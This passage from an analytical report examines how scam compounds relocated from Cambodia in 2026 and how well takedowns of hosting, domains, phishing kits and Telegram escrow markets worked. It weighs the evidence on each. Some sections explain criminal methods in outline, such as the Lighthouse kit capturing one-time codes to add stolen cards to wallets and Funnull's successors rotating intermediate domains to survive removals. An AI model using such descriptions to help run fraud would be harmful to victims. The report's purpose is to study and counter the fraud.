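Many operators split into smaller teams and moved into hotels, restaurants and apartments, some in Cambodia and some abroad. The evidence that a particular foreign operation came from Cambodia varies widely. In Vietnam it is an indictment, while for Madagascar it is mostly a news report, The Standard's *Scam centres relocated from Cambodia operate in Madagascar*.

| Place | Date | What turned up | Link to Cambodia |
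|---|---|---|---|
| Near Poipet, Cambodia | Early 2026 | Workers from the Chrey Thum compound | Documented by two survivors and photographs (Amnesty International) |
| Chilaw, Sri Lanka | Early 2026 | Over 150 foreigners in a seaside hotel | Inferred from timing (Lowy Institute) |
| Thanh Hoa, Vietnam | June to October 2026 | 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese charged over scams run from a hotel | Documented in the indictment (Le) |
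| Madagascar | Reported by November 2026 | 148 Chinese nationals extradited to China | Reported, but nationality alone doesn't establish it (The Standard) |
| Pakistan | October 2026 | Advert for a model to work nights | Inferred from its place in a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia (Le) |

The Vietnamese group rented its hotel in June 2026 and brought equipment and data from Cambodia. The data may be more valuable than the equipment, since a crew that keeps its contact lists and chat records doesn't have to start again with strangers. The group targeted people in Japan, China, Taiwan, the United States, India and South Korea. It avoided Vietnamese victims and staff so as not to attract the local police, but they caught its members within about four months.

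Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese scam investigator, told Le that most of the scam teams that came to Vietnam are small groups whose founders learned scamming in Cambodia's compounds and then started their own operations. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst, has noticed that scams often move to the workers' home countries. Closing a compound may therefore create competitors to its owner as well as causing him to relocate.

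In Sri Lanka, arrests in the first three months of 2026 passed half the total for all of 2025, and the Lowy Institute article projected more than 600 cases for the year, about double the previous level. If "cases" means people, the projection was unreliable, because a single raid on the hotel in Chilaw accounted for most of that first quarter. Later arrests confirmed the rise, however. By May, police had arrested more than 1,000 foreigners since January, most of them from China, Vietnam and India. Officials and researchers attribute this to syndicates leaving Cambodia and Myanmar for a country with easy tourist visas, good internet connections and weak cybercrime enforcement. The timing fits, but syndicates might have expanded into Sri Lanka for the same reasons without a crackdown anywhere else.

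Ugandan survivors provided a second piece of evidence about Madagascar. They told Humanity Research Consultancy, a British anti-trafficking group, that Chinese bosses had used large joining bonuses to recruit people who had come home from Southeast Asian compounds and were struggling with debt. Their account connects some of the staff in Madagascar to Southeast Asia, though not necessarily to Cambodia, and it doesn't show that any particular operation moved.

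### The people who came out

Managers held Winta in a dark room near Poipet for ten days, beat her and handcuffed her to a chair. Then they drove her and others to the edge of town at night and left them. Police soon arrived with an electric shock baton, photographed each person, and told them to leave the area or go back to the compound. Winta had no passport or money. She rang several countries' consular services, but nobody answered.

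She was one of 73 survivors from 20 compounds whom Amnesty International interviewed. All of them met the international definition of a trafficking victim, but Cambodia had not recognised any of them as victims. Officials generally treated people leaving the compounds as illegal immigrants. Some had to borrow money to pay fines for overstaying visas that their captors had never let them renew. The earlier Amnesty statement *Cambodia* notes that the government has claimed to have freed more than 3,000 trafficking victims, and people who received proper help may have been less likely to talk to Amnesty. Even so, a working system for identifying victims would probably have recognised at least some of the 73.

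By August the government said it had rescued and deported 58,266 foreigners. Thousands of others had been stranded without money or papers, and scam bosses were looking for them because of their experience running long romance scams. Taylor told Le that some were considering going back to scam work. Paying for flights home and helping with debts would have been a cheap way to deprive operators of trained staff, but Cambodia largely left that to charities and embassies.

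### Did moving weaken them?

The Lowy Institute article says that enforcement in one place "just displaces" the networks. History gives this some support. Franceschini and colleagues trace the industry from Taiwan in the 1990s to mainland China and then, in the early 2010s, to Southeast Asia. Police pressure forced each move, and the industry ended up larger than ever. But in Southeast Asia it found cheap buildings and powerful protectors. A team in a Vietnamese hotel has neither and has to avoid being noticed, which is difficult with 89 people and probably impossible with several thousand.

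Setup costs are unlikely to keep operators from restarting. Hieu estimates that a 15-person operation in Vietnam costs less than $4,000 to set up with second-hand phones and computers, and with stolen data, scripts and laundering services bought over Telegram. At roughly $350 a day per scammer, the team would bring in $5,250 a day and recover its costs within a day of reaching normal income, although a new crew might wait weeks for its first victim to pay.

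Normal income may be lower after a move, however. Police estimate that the Thanh Hoa group stole 50 billion dong, nearly $2 million. If its 89 accused worked there for three to four months, they took between about $180 and $245 a day each, well below the old benchmark of $350. One hotel is weak evidence, and police usually find only some of the victims, but few other cases allow this comparison for a relocated crew.

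Labour probably costs more too, because recruiters now seem to fill more posts with willing applicants, who expect wages. The advert for Pakistan offered a model $4,000 to $5,000 a month. AI could offset some of this cost if it lets a small team do the work of a large one.

Blue Dragon, an anti-trafficking charity based in Vietnam, told the Associated Press that calls from trafficked people had dropped drastically but hadn't stopped. Its founder has no doubt that some Cambodian compounds have closed. The drop is good evidence that fewer people were both held in Cambodia and able to reach the charity. It is weaker evidence that fraud fell, because people working willingly from a rented flat can commit it just as well.

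Experienced managers have also started posting their CVs on Telegram, listing the languages they speak, the countries they have targeted and the size of the teams they have run. Mina Chiang of Humanity Research Consultancy sees this as a sign of a mature and resilient labour market, but it could equally reflect unemployment. Managers with secure jobs have less reason to advertise, and a crackdown on the Chinese-language recruitment channels may have made it harder to find work quietly.

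Arrests abroad don't show what share of the people in Cambodia's fraud operations are still committing fraud. About 1,240 people were arrested in Sri Lanka, charged in Vietnam or extradited from Madagascar, which is 2 percent of the 58,266 Cambodia says it deported. Police surely missed most of the relocated crews, and others stayed in Cambodia or went to Myanmar, so the true share must be higher, but it could be 10 percent or 80 percent.

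On balance, the move probably hurt operators a good deal in 2026. They lost large buildings, captive workers and, in Chen's case, a protector of the whole business. It is much less certain that victims lost less money. The UN's latest estimate of scam losses is for 2025, before the compounds emptied, and an annual total for 2026 would combine losses to Cambodia's operators with losses to operators elsewhere.

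Blockchain tracing could provide better data. Tracing companies could follow monthly payments through 2026 into the wallets of operations that were in Cambodia in December 2025. If the operators only moved, payments should dip for some weeks and then return to their old level. If the move weakened them, payments should settle at a lower level or many of the wallets should stay inactive. Operators often change wallets when they move, which would look like a collapse, so researchers would also need to check the trend against victims' reports. Compounds in Myanmar would be a reasonable comparison group if researchers could exclude the crews that arrived from Cambodia.

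Job adverts would also help. Ngeth collected 4,991 of them from Telegram channels between 2023 and 2026. If the adverts after January 2026 offer higher pay for the same work, operators are finding staff harder to replace, and the crackdown has raised their costs even where it failed to shut them down.

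## Removing hosting, domains and accounts

A scam crew can move from a Cambodian compound to a Vietnamese hotel without changing its website, because the site runs on rented servers elsewhere. American courts and sanctions can reach many of the companies that supply the servers and domain names. Since 2025, the US government and several technology companies have repeatedly used these legal tools. They have published many figures on what they removed, but very few on how much fraud this prevented.

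### From a domain name to the victim's screen

Suppose a romance-baiting worker sends a victim a link to a trading platform. The operator has already bought the link's domain name from a registrar, a company that sells such names. The registrar enters it in the database of a registry, the organisation that runs every name with a particular ending, such as .com or .top. Either the registrar or the registry can suspend the name so that nobody can use it to reach the site. An American court can also order the American company that runs .com to hand over a name, so that visitors see a police notice instead of the site.

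When the victim taps the link, her phone sends the domain name to a resolver, which translates it into an IP address, the number that identifies a server. Her mobile carrier or internet provider usually runs the resolver and can set it to block chosen domains. Whalebone, which sells this kind of filtering, blocked more than 7,000 domains in just over a month in early 2026, according to Hájek's *Tracking a Smishing Campaign Targeting US Telecom Customers* (2026). The domains led to fake pages about expiring reward points for customers of Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T. Blocking protects only people who use a filtered resolver, because the site itself stays online.

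A site's IP address may belong to a hosting company, which can shut down the server or close the customer's account. Often, though, it belongs to a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers around the world that relay traffic between a site and its visitors. A CDN makes pages load faster and hides the original server's location. Its owner can also drop a customer. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest CDNs, removed hundreds of domains and accounts belonging to RaccoonO365, a phishing kit. Phishing kits are ready-made software, usually rented, for producing fake websites that collect passwords or card details. A kit's operators can respond by finding another CDN or sending visitors straight to the original server.

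The value of a removal depends on how long the fraud needs the site. A fake toll-payment page can defraud someone in a few minutes, so if a registrar suspends it after two days, it may already have deceived most of its victims. A fake trading platform has to stay up for weeks while the victim watches imaginary profits grow. Losing it causes the operator more trouble, but the worker who talks to the victim every day can give her the new address.

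### Hiding among legitimate customers

Some hosting companies call themselves "bulletproof", which means they promise to ignore complaints. These hosts have few honest customers, so banks and security companies can block their entire networks with little disruption, but they can't do that to Amazon or Google. Sites on a big company's network also load quickly, and automated checks are less likely to flag them.

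In a one-week snapshot from June 2026, 47.3 percent of phishing sites were on Cloudflare's network, 16.5 percent on Google's and 13.5 percent on Amazon's, according to OpenPhish's *7-Day Phishing Trends*. The security company Kaspersky (2026) counted over 390,000 phishing attacks through legitimate cloud platforms in 12 months. The biggest providers will have the most customers of every kind, so neither figure shows that they are unusually careless. OpenPhish's snapshot covers all kinds of phishing, about half of it aimed at social network users, so fake trading platforms may be distributed differently across hosts.

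One CDN address can serve thousands of unrelated sites, so an internet provider that blocks the address to stop a fake trading platform may also cut its customers off from a clinic's booking page. Blocking a whole network does far more damage for a modest gain. *Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (Munny, Alam and colleagues, 2025) examined 67,907 domains that the State of Oklahoma had confirmed as toll scams and found 7,978, about 12 percent, on Cloudflare's network. The true share may be higher because a suspended domain often has no address left to look up. Blocking Cloudflare would have stopped those 7,978 domains but made millions of honest sites unreachable.

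Closing individual accounts is more precise, but the provider has to find each one, and closing the wrong one can take a small business offline. There are no good estimates of how often either kind of harm occurs, so it is hard to say how aggressive providers should be.

### Funnull after the sanctions

Funnull Technology, a company based in the Philippines, sold a service that hid scam sites among legitimate ones. It bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, according to *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, the Treasury Department's May 2025 announcement of sanctions on Funnull and its Chinese administrator, Liu Lizhi. Funnull also supplied website templates and used software to generate large numbers of domain names. When a provider took down a site, the customer could quickly switch to another domain name and IP address.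 In October 2024 Silent Push, a security company, reported that more than 200,000 web addresses had run through Funnull in a month, and that software had generated over 95 percent of them.

The Treasury linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI, so it looked like an excellent chokepoint, but the losses attributed to it were relatively small. American victims of these sites had reported losing just over $200 million in total. The average loss was more than $150,000, which implies roughly 1,300 victims. Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to this type of fraud in 2024 alone. Either investigators had matched only a small share of victims to particular sites, or most of Funnull's sites had very few victims.

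The sanctions barred American companies from doing business with Funnull, so cloud companies had to remove any Funnull accounts they could recognise. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* warned after the sanctions that Funnull's administrator might still have accounts with a number of firms.

The network was running under new names by April 2026, according to Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026). One front company, Bole CDN, claimed to have served 10,000 clients since 2015, but its domain dated from March 2025. That was two months before the sanctions and two months after the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described how Funnull routed criminals' traffic through American cloud companies. The operators may therefore have started preparing as soon as they attracted publicity.

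They also changed how they directed visitors. A customer's domain leads to an IP address through one or sometimes two intermediate domains that the network controls. By changing the address behind an intermediate domain, the network can move every customer site that relies on it. The network used to have nine main intermediate domains, which investigators could watch, but it now has over 175 with random names.

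Silent Push's examples suggest that good hosting became harder to keep. Some Amazon addresses had stayed connected to the network for months, in one case for seven in a row. Later, the addresses behind one intermediate domain typically lasted about a month before removal. Another domain lost its last Microsoft address in October 2025, and by April 2026 it depended on a single address at a Hong Kong host. However, Cloudflare addresses stayed attached to a third domain for over 14 months.

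These are selected cases, and Silent Push sells a tool for tracing this kind of chain. The company also states that the network causes over $300 million in reported losses a day. That would be about $110 billion a year, 15 times what Americans reported losing to all cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. SecurityWeek's article on the same research puts the total at more than $200 million, which is consistent with the Treasury's figure.

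Many of the network's sites started refusing visitors with American IP addresses, which may be the biggest change for victims. The network also expanded in Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Silent Push interprets the block as a way to hide from American investigators, but it also keeps out American victims unless the scammers teach them to disguise their location. The sanctions may therefore have protected some Americans and shifted the fraud to people whose governments have less power over cloud companies. Americans' total reported losses to this type of fraud still rose by 24 percent in 2025, although the sanctions were in force for only seven months of that year.

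### Seizing 503 investment sites

In November 2025 the US attorney in Washington launched the Scam Center Strike Force, a group of federal prosecutors and investigators that coordinates much of the American campaign. The group announced in April 2026 that it had seized 503 domains of fake investment platforms. According to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*, victims had identified all the domains to agents from Operation Level Up, the FBI's programme for warning people while they are being scammed.

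The list was well chosen, because each domain on it had at least one known victim, whereas most machine-generated domains may never take money from anyone. But all 503 ended in .com, where American courts have the most power, and an operator can easily choose another ending. Only 1.3 percent of the toll-scam domains that Munny and colleagues studied ended in .com. The most common endings, .xin and .top, together accounted for 55 percent.

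The Strike Force also reported that it had earlier seized the domain of a fake trading platform belonging to Tai Chang, the Myanmar compound where Safeer Koorimannil posed as Ella. The operators launched a similar site under another name, and the Strike Force seized that one too. It did not say how soon the replacement appeared or how many of the old site's victims moved to it, so it is unclear whether the first seizure achieved much.

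Arresting the people who rebuild the sites can have a longer effect than removing the sites. Prosecutors charged two alleged managers of Shunda, another compound in Myanmar. After a rebel army seized it in November 2025, the two men went to Cambodia and tried to resume the fraud there, according to the Justice Department. They tried this after losing a whole compound, so removing a domain name would hardly have stopped them. In early 2026 they decided to return to Myanmar, but Thai police arrested them on the way.

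### Lighthouse and the other phishing kits

Many Americans have received a text about an unpaid road toll. Lighthouse, a Chinese phishing kit, let people with little technical skill send such texts and build the sites behind them. The victim enters her card details on a copy of the toll company's website. The fake site immediately tries to add the card to an Apple or Google wallet on the scammer's phone. Her bank sends her a one-time code to confirm the addition, and the fake site asks for that code. Once she types it in, the scammer can use her card in shops. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that a person has to run this step live because the codes expire within minutes.

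On 12 November 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people over Lighthouse, which it said had harmed more than a million victims in 120 countries. The defendants were unlikely to appear in a New York court. Ford Merrill, a researcher who tracks these groups, told KrebsOnSecurity that a default judgment could still help, because most of the sites made with such kits sat on the networks of two Chinese companies, Tencent and Alibaba. Google could show them the judgment, demand that they shut the sites down, and threaten to add them to the case if they refused.

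Lighthouse closed within days. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Chinese ‘Lighthouse’ Phishing Kit Disrupted Following Lawsuit* reports that its operators told customers their cloud server had been shut down because of complaints. Merrill expected the operators to return after a while, perhaps under another name. The evidence that they came back is slight. CrimsonVector, a small analysis site, linked three scam texts from March 2026 to the Lighthouse kit, but a former customer with a copy of the software could have sent them.

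The trade in phishing kits survived. In December 2025 Google sued the makers of a second kit, Darcula, which had been used to steal nearly 900,000 card numbers, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Sues Chinese ‘Darcula’ Group Over Alleged Phishing Scheme* (2025). Five months later, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) examined a dozen mature Chinese-language phishing services, so Lighthouse customers who wanted to continue had many alternatives.

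Outsider is the most obvious place to look for those customers. The kit had been on sale since July 2023 and was heavily used after Lighthouse closed, though how heavily depends on what one counts.

| What was counted for Outsider | Number | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web links | Over 1.59 million | 14 November 2025 to 14 April 2026 | Google |
| Phishing pages | Over 100,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 | Group-IB |
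| Domains | Over 10,000 | Before the June 2026 takedown | Group-IB |
| Active users who had bought the kit | Over 230 | Before the June 2026 takedown | Group-IB |

Google's count comes from its complaint, quoted in ChatAI's *Google Sues Chinese Phishing Group for Using Gemini AI*. It starts just after Lighthouse closed, but without a similar count from before, it can't show that Outsider grew as a result. Lighthouse's customers very likely switched to Outsider, since they kept their skills, their phones and their lists of phone numbers, but nobody seems to have measured this. Researchers could compare the membership of the two kits' Telegram groups, or check whether people who had sent Lighthouse links started sending Outsider ones.

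### What the Outsider takedown achieved

In June 2026 Google sued the people behind Outsider, and the FBI announced a takedown, Operation Ghost Hook, with Google and the telecoms company Lumen. The FBI seized the domains of the kit's main servers, its online shop, thousands of phishing domains registered through American companies, and about $100,000 from its payment wallets. Officials put the losses from Outsider at $1.9 billion and linked its domains to nearly 3.9 million stolen cards, according to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*.

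Within a month Group-IB had found over 700 new pages, and trade outlets reported that the kit had survived. It had, but it may have been much weaker. The earlier total of more than 100,000 pages in six months averages about 16,700 a month, so 700 would be a fall of 96 percent. However, Group-IB also describes the 700 as domains. Compared with the 10,000 earlier domains, the monthly rate fell by only 58 percent if those appeared over the same six months, and not at all if they built up over 14 months or more. Group-IB may also have missed more new sites than before, because the developer had deleted the Telegram channel its researchers had been monitoring.

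Phishing as a whole did not decline. APWG (2026), an industry group that collects phishing reports, recorded 425,808 attacks in June 2026, a third more than in May and the highest monthly total since April 2023. Any reduction from the Outsider takedown was too small to see in the total. This doesn't show that the takedown failed, because it came almost halfway through the month and most of the attacks probably had nothing to do with Outsider.

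Customers would probably make the effort to find another kit because kits cost so little compared with the money stolen using them. Subscriptions cost as little as $88 a week. At that price, 230 customers would bring in about $1.05 million a year. If the $1.9 billion in losses accumulated evenly from July 2023, victims were losing about $650 million a year, so the software cost roughly a sixth of one percent of what its users stole. Some customers surely paid more, but even if a takedown made kits ten times as expensive, it would barely reduce the profits from using one, so it would hurt customers mainly if they couldn't get another kit at any price.

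The most useful thing the FBI took may have been data about the kit's customers, which it got using an Outsider Telegram bot. The data could lead to arrests and help investigators see which kit those customers use next.

### Does AI make sites quicker to rebuild?

AI now builds some of these pages. Darcula used to rely on fixed templates, but a customer can now give it a real website's address and have it generate a copy, including the layout and code. Outsider's makers gave customers step-by-step instructions for producing pages with Gemini and other AI tools, and customers could paste those pages into the kit's editor.

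This must save some time for a scammer who wants to imitate a company that no template covers, though Lighthouse already offered over 600 templates and Outsider 267. It's much less clear that it speeds up recovery from a takedown. An operator who still has the files of a lost site can upload them to another server without redesigning anything. Most of the automation in Funnull's network generates names and switches addresses, which needs no generative AI. After the 2023 seizures, attack-for-hire websites took a median of 42 hours to come back, but the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site was only two hours. Building pages faster would therefore have saved their operators little time.

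AI may instead help sites last longer before a takedown. Group-IB found that Outsider's pages followed a naming pattern, with an initial letter for each stage of the fraud, and recommended using it to find new sites. If AI makes every page unique, defenders lose such clues. Google's analysts make this argument about Darcula, though they do not measure how much longer its AI-generated pages survive. A fair test would compare how long AI-generated and template pages from the same kit last, and how long each customer takes to replace a lost page.

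### The Disruption Weeks

The largest removals of accounts have come from Disruption Weeks. Meta and the Thai police ran two before the Strike Force held its first in Washington in May 2026. Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* gives the results of the two run with the Thai police. *Coordinated scam center compound crackdown in Asia nets arrests, IP address disconnections* (Starks, 2026) covers the latest, in Bangkok.

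| Operation | Accounts disrupted | Cryptocurrency frozen | Arrests | Source of the account figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, December 2025 | 59,000, including pages and groups | – | 6 warrants | Meta |
| Thailand, March 2026 | Over 150,000 | – | 21 | Meta |
| Washington, May 2026 | Over 1.4 million, including email | $3.8 million | 7 | Strike Force, from companies' actions |
| Bangkok, reported December 2026 | 200,000 | $8.6 million | 54 | FBI director, for Meta's accounts |

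An October event covered West Africa for the first time. The account totals do not show a trend, because the May figure covers several companies and the others cover only Meta. The frozen sums are very small compared with reported losses. Prosecutors say one worker at Shunda took over $3 million from a single American.

The price of an account gives a rough limit on what account removals cost the industry. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that an identity for setting up a new profile cost $70 to $100. Replacing all 1.4 million accounts at that price would cost operators $98 million to $140 million, which is up to 2 percent of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing in 2025. The real cost was probably much lower, since many of the accounts must have been cheap ones that workers used to send opening messages. But a worker who loses a well-established profile may also lose conversations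 with people who were about to pay, and a count of accounts doesn't show how many were of each kind.

For the Bangkok operation, Silent Push tracked 4,036 domains and found that the number of active IP addresses behind them fell by 46 percent over the operation and the weeks before it, which is a slightly better measure than a count. It also said that 2,874 priority addresses had been disrupted. Kash Patel, the FBI director, repeated that number and added that the internet disruptions had "significantly impacted" 45 scam centres. He did not say how long any loss of connection lasted or whether the centres had a backup.

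The 46 percent figure needs a comparison group. Scam domains become inactive over time anyway, because operators abandon old names and move to new ones. Silent Push had found that the groups behind the toll texts rotated their domains so often that about 25,000 were active in any eight-day period. Some of the 4,036 would therefore have become inactive without the operation. A researcher could track a similar list that nobody targeted and count the new domains the same operators registered in the meantime. An outside researcher would be better placed to do this than Silent Push, which took part in the operation and promotes its role in it.

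These figures are counts of things removed, with one exception that relates more directly to losses. In the Bangkok operation, investigators identified a small number of new American and Australian victims and notified them, as the FBI does in Operation Level Up.

### Are scammers running out of providers?

Michael Sweeney, who directs research at Silent Push, told Starks that scammers are "running out of providers to leverage". If he is right, the removals should start to last longer, because each replacement will be harder to find.

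The best evidence for his claim is his company's own account of Funnull's successors, some of which lost Amazon and Microsoft addresses faster than before. But the account also includes evidence against it: in 2025, one of the network's intermediate domains used addresses from nearly 40 networks. It may still be true, more narrowly, that scammers are running short of reputable American providers that fail to notice them. Tracking the price of hosting that tolerates scams would help settle the matter, because the price should rise if such hosting is becoming scarce.

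Registration of toll-scam domains appears concentrated among a few registrars. One registrar, Dominet (HK) Limited, had sold 72.9 percent of the domains that Munny and colleagues studied, and three registrars had sold 91.8 percent. GoDaddy and Namecheap, two of the biggest registrars in the ordinary market, had each sold less than 0.1 percent. Registrations also came in bursts, with 24,342 in February 2025 alone. A registrar that noticed thousands of toll-related names in a few weeks could refuse to sell more.

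Yet the dominant supplier may be easy to replace. In early 2026 the security company Cyble found over 16,800 domains imitating American toll and vehicle-registration sites. According to a summary on daily.dev, most came through Gname, which had sold only 8.1 percent of the earlier set, and the preferred endings were now .bond, .cc and .cfd. Different criminals may have run the two campaigns, so this doesn't prove that anyone switched. But switching would fit what happened in the spam trade, where sellers moved easily between registrars.

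Suspending domains after they are sold has not stopped the texts either. Munny and colleagues do not give the overall share of domains suspended, but their published rank averages imply that registrars and registries had suspended about 79 percent. They also do not report how long each domain worked before it was suspended. Their model predicts suspension from the registrar and the domain ending with 80.4 percent accuracy, only slightly better than the roughly 79 percent achieved by always guessing "suspended".

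The best measurement for hosting comes from *A Bulletproof Business?* by Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026), who analysed 1.1 million Telegram messages collected for an earlier study. The messages were posted in 167 cybercrime groups and channels between January 2023 and March 2025. They trained software to recognise adverts for infrastructure such as hosting, remote computers and bulk email systems, and it flagged 207,244 messages. In a sample they checked by hand, about four in five flagged messages were such adverts. More than a third of the flagged messages advertised "bulletproof" service.

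No seller dominated this market. Of the 2,010 accounts that advertised, the busiest posted 3.4 percent of the adverts, the top ten posted 18 percent, and the top 50 posted 48 percent. If police removed all 50, almost 2,000 accounts would remain, and those had posted just over half of the adverts. Most of the more active sellers also offered several kinds of infrastructure, so a customer who lost a server might buy a replacement from someone who already sold them email tools.

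These figures can't show whether supply has shrunk since the sanctions and Disruption Weeks, because the data stop two months before the first of them. They also cover cybercrime in general and measure adverts rather than sales. Many sellers might be reselling space from the same few hosting companies, which would make the supply more concentrated than it looks. Silent Push describes one such company, CTG Server, as the backbone of Funnull's successors. An investigator could test whether sellers share hosts by buying from 50 of them and tracing each server to its network, much as Levchenko and colleagues used test purchases to find the banks behind spam.

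The places where sellers advertise are far more concentrated than the sellers. A single Telegram community carried 50.3 percent of the adverts. Ricaldi and colleagues warn that its sellers could move elsewhere if Telegram closed it, and half of the ten busiest sellers already advertised in more than one community. But buyers would have to find them again and decide whom to trust. The closure of the HackForums section for attack-for-hire adverts suggests that the effects of such a closure can last for months, even when sellers keep their servers.

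## Closing the escrow markets that supply scammers

Scam crews buy tools and hire launderers on guarantee marketplaces. These marketplaces offer a much larger test than HackForums of whether closing a place where buyers and sellers meet does lasting damage. Huione, Tudou and Xinbi dominated the trade in turn, and all three closed or went offline between May 2025 and September 2026, for different reasons and with different results.

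### How strangers trade without contracts

Suppose a launderer in Phnom Penh wants work from scam crews that have never met him. Neither side can sue if the other cheats, so he contacts a marketplace's customer service staff and leaves a security deposit in USDT. On Huione, sellers of phishing kits or malware usually deposited a few thousand dollars, while launderers who handled large sums deposited 20,000 to 70,000 USDT, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. The marketplace then opens a numbered Telegram group for the launderer under its own brand and advertises the size of his deposit.

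When a customer wants to hire a launderer, an administrator adds both to a separate chat. The customer pays the market, which holds the money until both sides confirm that the job is done. If they disagree, the administrator decides who gets the money and can compensate the customer from the launderer's deposit. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* explains that many users also keep their funds in wallets that the market provides without any meaningful identity check.

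Criminals elsewhere have developed a similar system. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studies a Russian-language forum where vendors sell software that hides malware. Moderators close the threads of vendors who break the rules and demand a deposit of $500 to $1,500 before reopening them. The study describes this arrangement as a substitute for contract law.

Recorded Future's *Evolution of Chinese-Language Guarantee Telegram Marketplaces* follows one group on a smaller market called Dabai. Public Group 301 opened in March 2025 with a deposit of 485 USDT, which later rose to 1,000. Its boss recruited teams to shop in South Korea and Japan, very likely with stolen card details like those that phishing kits collect. He asked for cosmetics from Seoul, and once posted a receipt for about $3,100 of Apple products. The market paid the teams after delivery, so they never had to deal with him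 directly, and police who arrest a shopper will struggle to find him. Even the larger deposit would have covered less than a third of that receipt, so the teams must have relied mainly on the market to hold his payments and judge disputes fairly.

### What scam crews buy

The markets sell almost everything a scam operation needs. *The Tudou Succession* (d'Eon, 2026) lists stolen personal data, SIM cards, social media accounts, servers, chat scripts, Starlink terminals and AI face-swapping among the offers on three recent markets. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic, writes in a RUSI commentary, *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, that some merchants have sold tasers and electrified shackles of the kind that compounds use on trafficked workers. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said there was evidence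 that Xinbi had recruited trafficking victims to work in compounds (Fox Business, *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans*).

Most of the money, however, goes through laundering and currency exchange. Sellers of scam technology received at least $375.9 million in cryptocurrency in 2024, according to Chainalysis figures in The Hacker News. Huione's vendors alone received over $4 billion in just the last three months of that year, more than ten times as much. Chainalysis also found that AI vendors' revenue grew by 1,900 percent a year from 2021 to 2024. If that is literally true, their revenue grew 8,000-fold in three years, so it must have started near zero.

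Closing an escrow market probably disrupts a crew's money laundering much more than its use of AI. A crew that has already bought a face-swap program can often keep using it after the market closes, but it has to launder every new payment.

### Why customers gather in one market

Xinbi received more than 90 percent of the deposits that CertiK's *In-Depth Research on the Telegram Escrow Market* traced to 20 markets still operating in 2026. CertiK, a blockchain security company, attributes this concentration to customers' trust in a market that has handled large sums and settled disputes for years, and to a network effect in which customers attract vendors, who attract more customers. The risk that a market will steal its customers' money presumably makes them trust large markets more, because a market that earns fees on a huge volume has more to lose by stealing. Deposits may strengthen the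 network effect, because a launderer who wanted to trade on five markets would have to lock up a deposit on each.

But starting a rival market is easy. Chainalysis, quoted in Uren (2025), *Telegram Is Cooperating with Authorities, for Now*, says a Telegram group takes minutes to create and needs no domain name or server. Robinson thinks dozens of nearly identical markets are waiting to replace Xinbi. Many scam crews need a guarantee marketplace, and one usually dominates, but its customers can all move to another, so no single market is a chokepoint for long. Robinson argues that the markets really depend on Telegram, which hosts them, and Tether, which issues the currency they use.

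### The bans of May 2025

Huione Guarantee, later renamed Haowang, opened in 2021 as part of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with close links to the country's ruling family. On 1 May 2025, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) named the group a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. On 13 May, Telegram removed thousands of channels belonging to Huione and its competitor Xinbi. FinCEN issued its final rule in October.

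Elliptic and WIRED each claimed credit for the ban. Elliptic had published research on both markets, and WIRED had asked Telegram about that research. Uren gives more weight to French prosecutors, who arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, in August 2024 after the company ignored thousands of legal requests. Telegram accepted four requests from the French authorities in the first three months of 2024 and 668 in the same months of 2025.

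Xinbi returned to Telegram within days under its old username, and its daily inflows rose by almost 90 percent. Huione could not recover its accounts, but it had prepared for this by buying 30 percent of another market, Tudou, in December 2024. It sent its vendors there, and Tudou's daily inflows rose nearly 70-fold.

These percentages don't show how the whole market changed. TRM Labs did not give Tudou's starting daily volume. A 70-fold rise would take it to $7 million if it started at $100,000, or $35 million if it started at $500,000. TRM Labs also describes Huione as having fallen to half its 2024 peak of $60 million a day, but Huione was already down to $30 million before the ban. It rose briefly to $40 million afterwards and then returned to $30 million, so the ban apparently made no lasting difference to its volume in the first few weeks.

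Huione's volume later fell by nearly 100 percent. It had tried to move its users to a different messaging app, ChatMe, but few followed. It is unclear how much of this collapse Telegram caused, because Huione was also deliberately handing its business to Tudou. According to TRM Labs, Huione announced on 11 May, two days before the ban, that it was closing its escrow service, which would suggest that FinCEN's finding had already persuaded the owners to retreat. Robinson, however, describes the announcement as a reaction to the ban.

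### Telegram stops enforcing

When Telegram banned the two markets, it said it always removed scamming and money laundering when it found them. WIRED's *Telegram Is Still Hosting a Sanctioned $21 Billion Crypto Scammer Black Market* reports that a month later, a spokesperson defended hosting such markets, arguing that China's financial controls left citizens needing "alternative avenues for moving funds internationally". Robinson reports that Telegram had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee marketplaces altogether.

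Some customers probably do use the markets to get around China's limits on sending money abroad, and an underground exchanger has little reason to care whether a client is hiding savings from the government or moving stolen money. But that argument could justify leaving open only the groups that exchange currency. Telegram could still have removed the ones selling stolen identities and fake investment sites. Robinson says Xinbi is almost entirely devoted to online scams.

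Xinbi had more than 233,000 users when Telegram banned it, and within about a year it had over half a million. In January 2026 Robinson told The Hacker News that Telegram was no longer acting against these markets, so they had no need to move to another app.

### Tudou closes and its channels go up for sale

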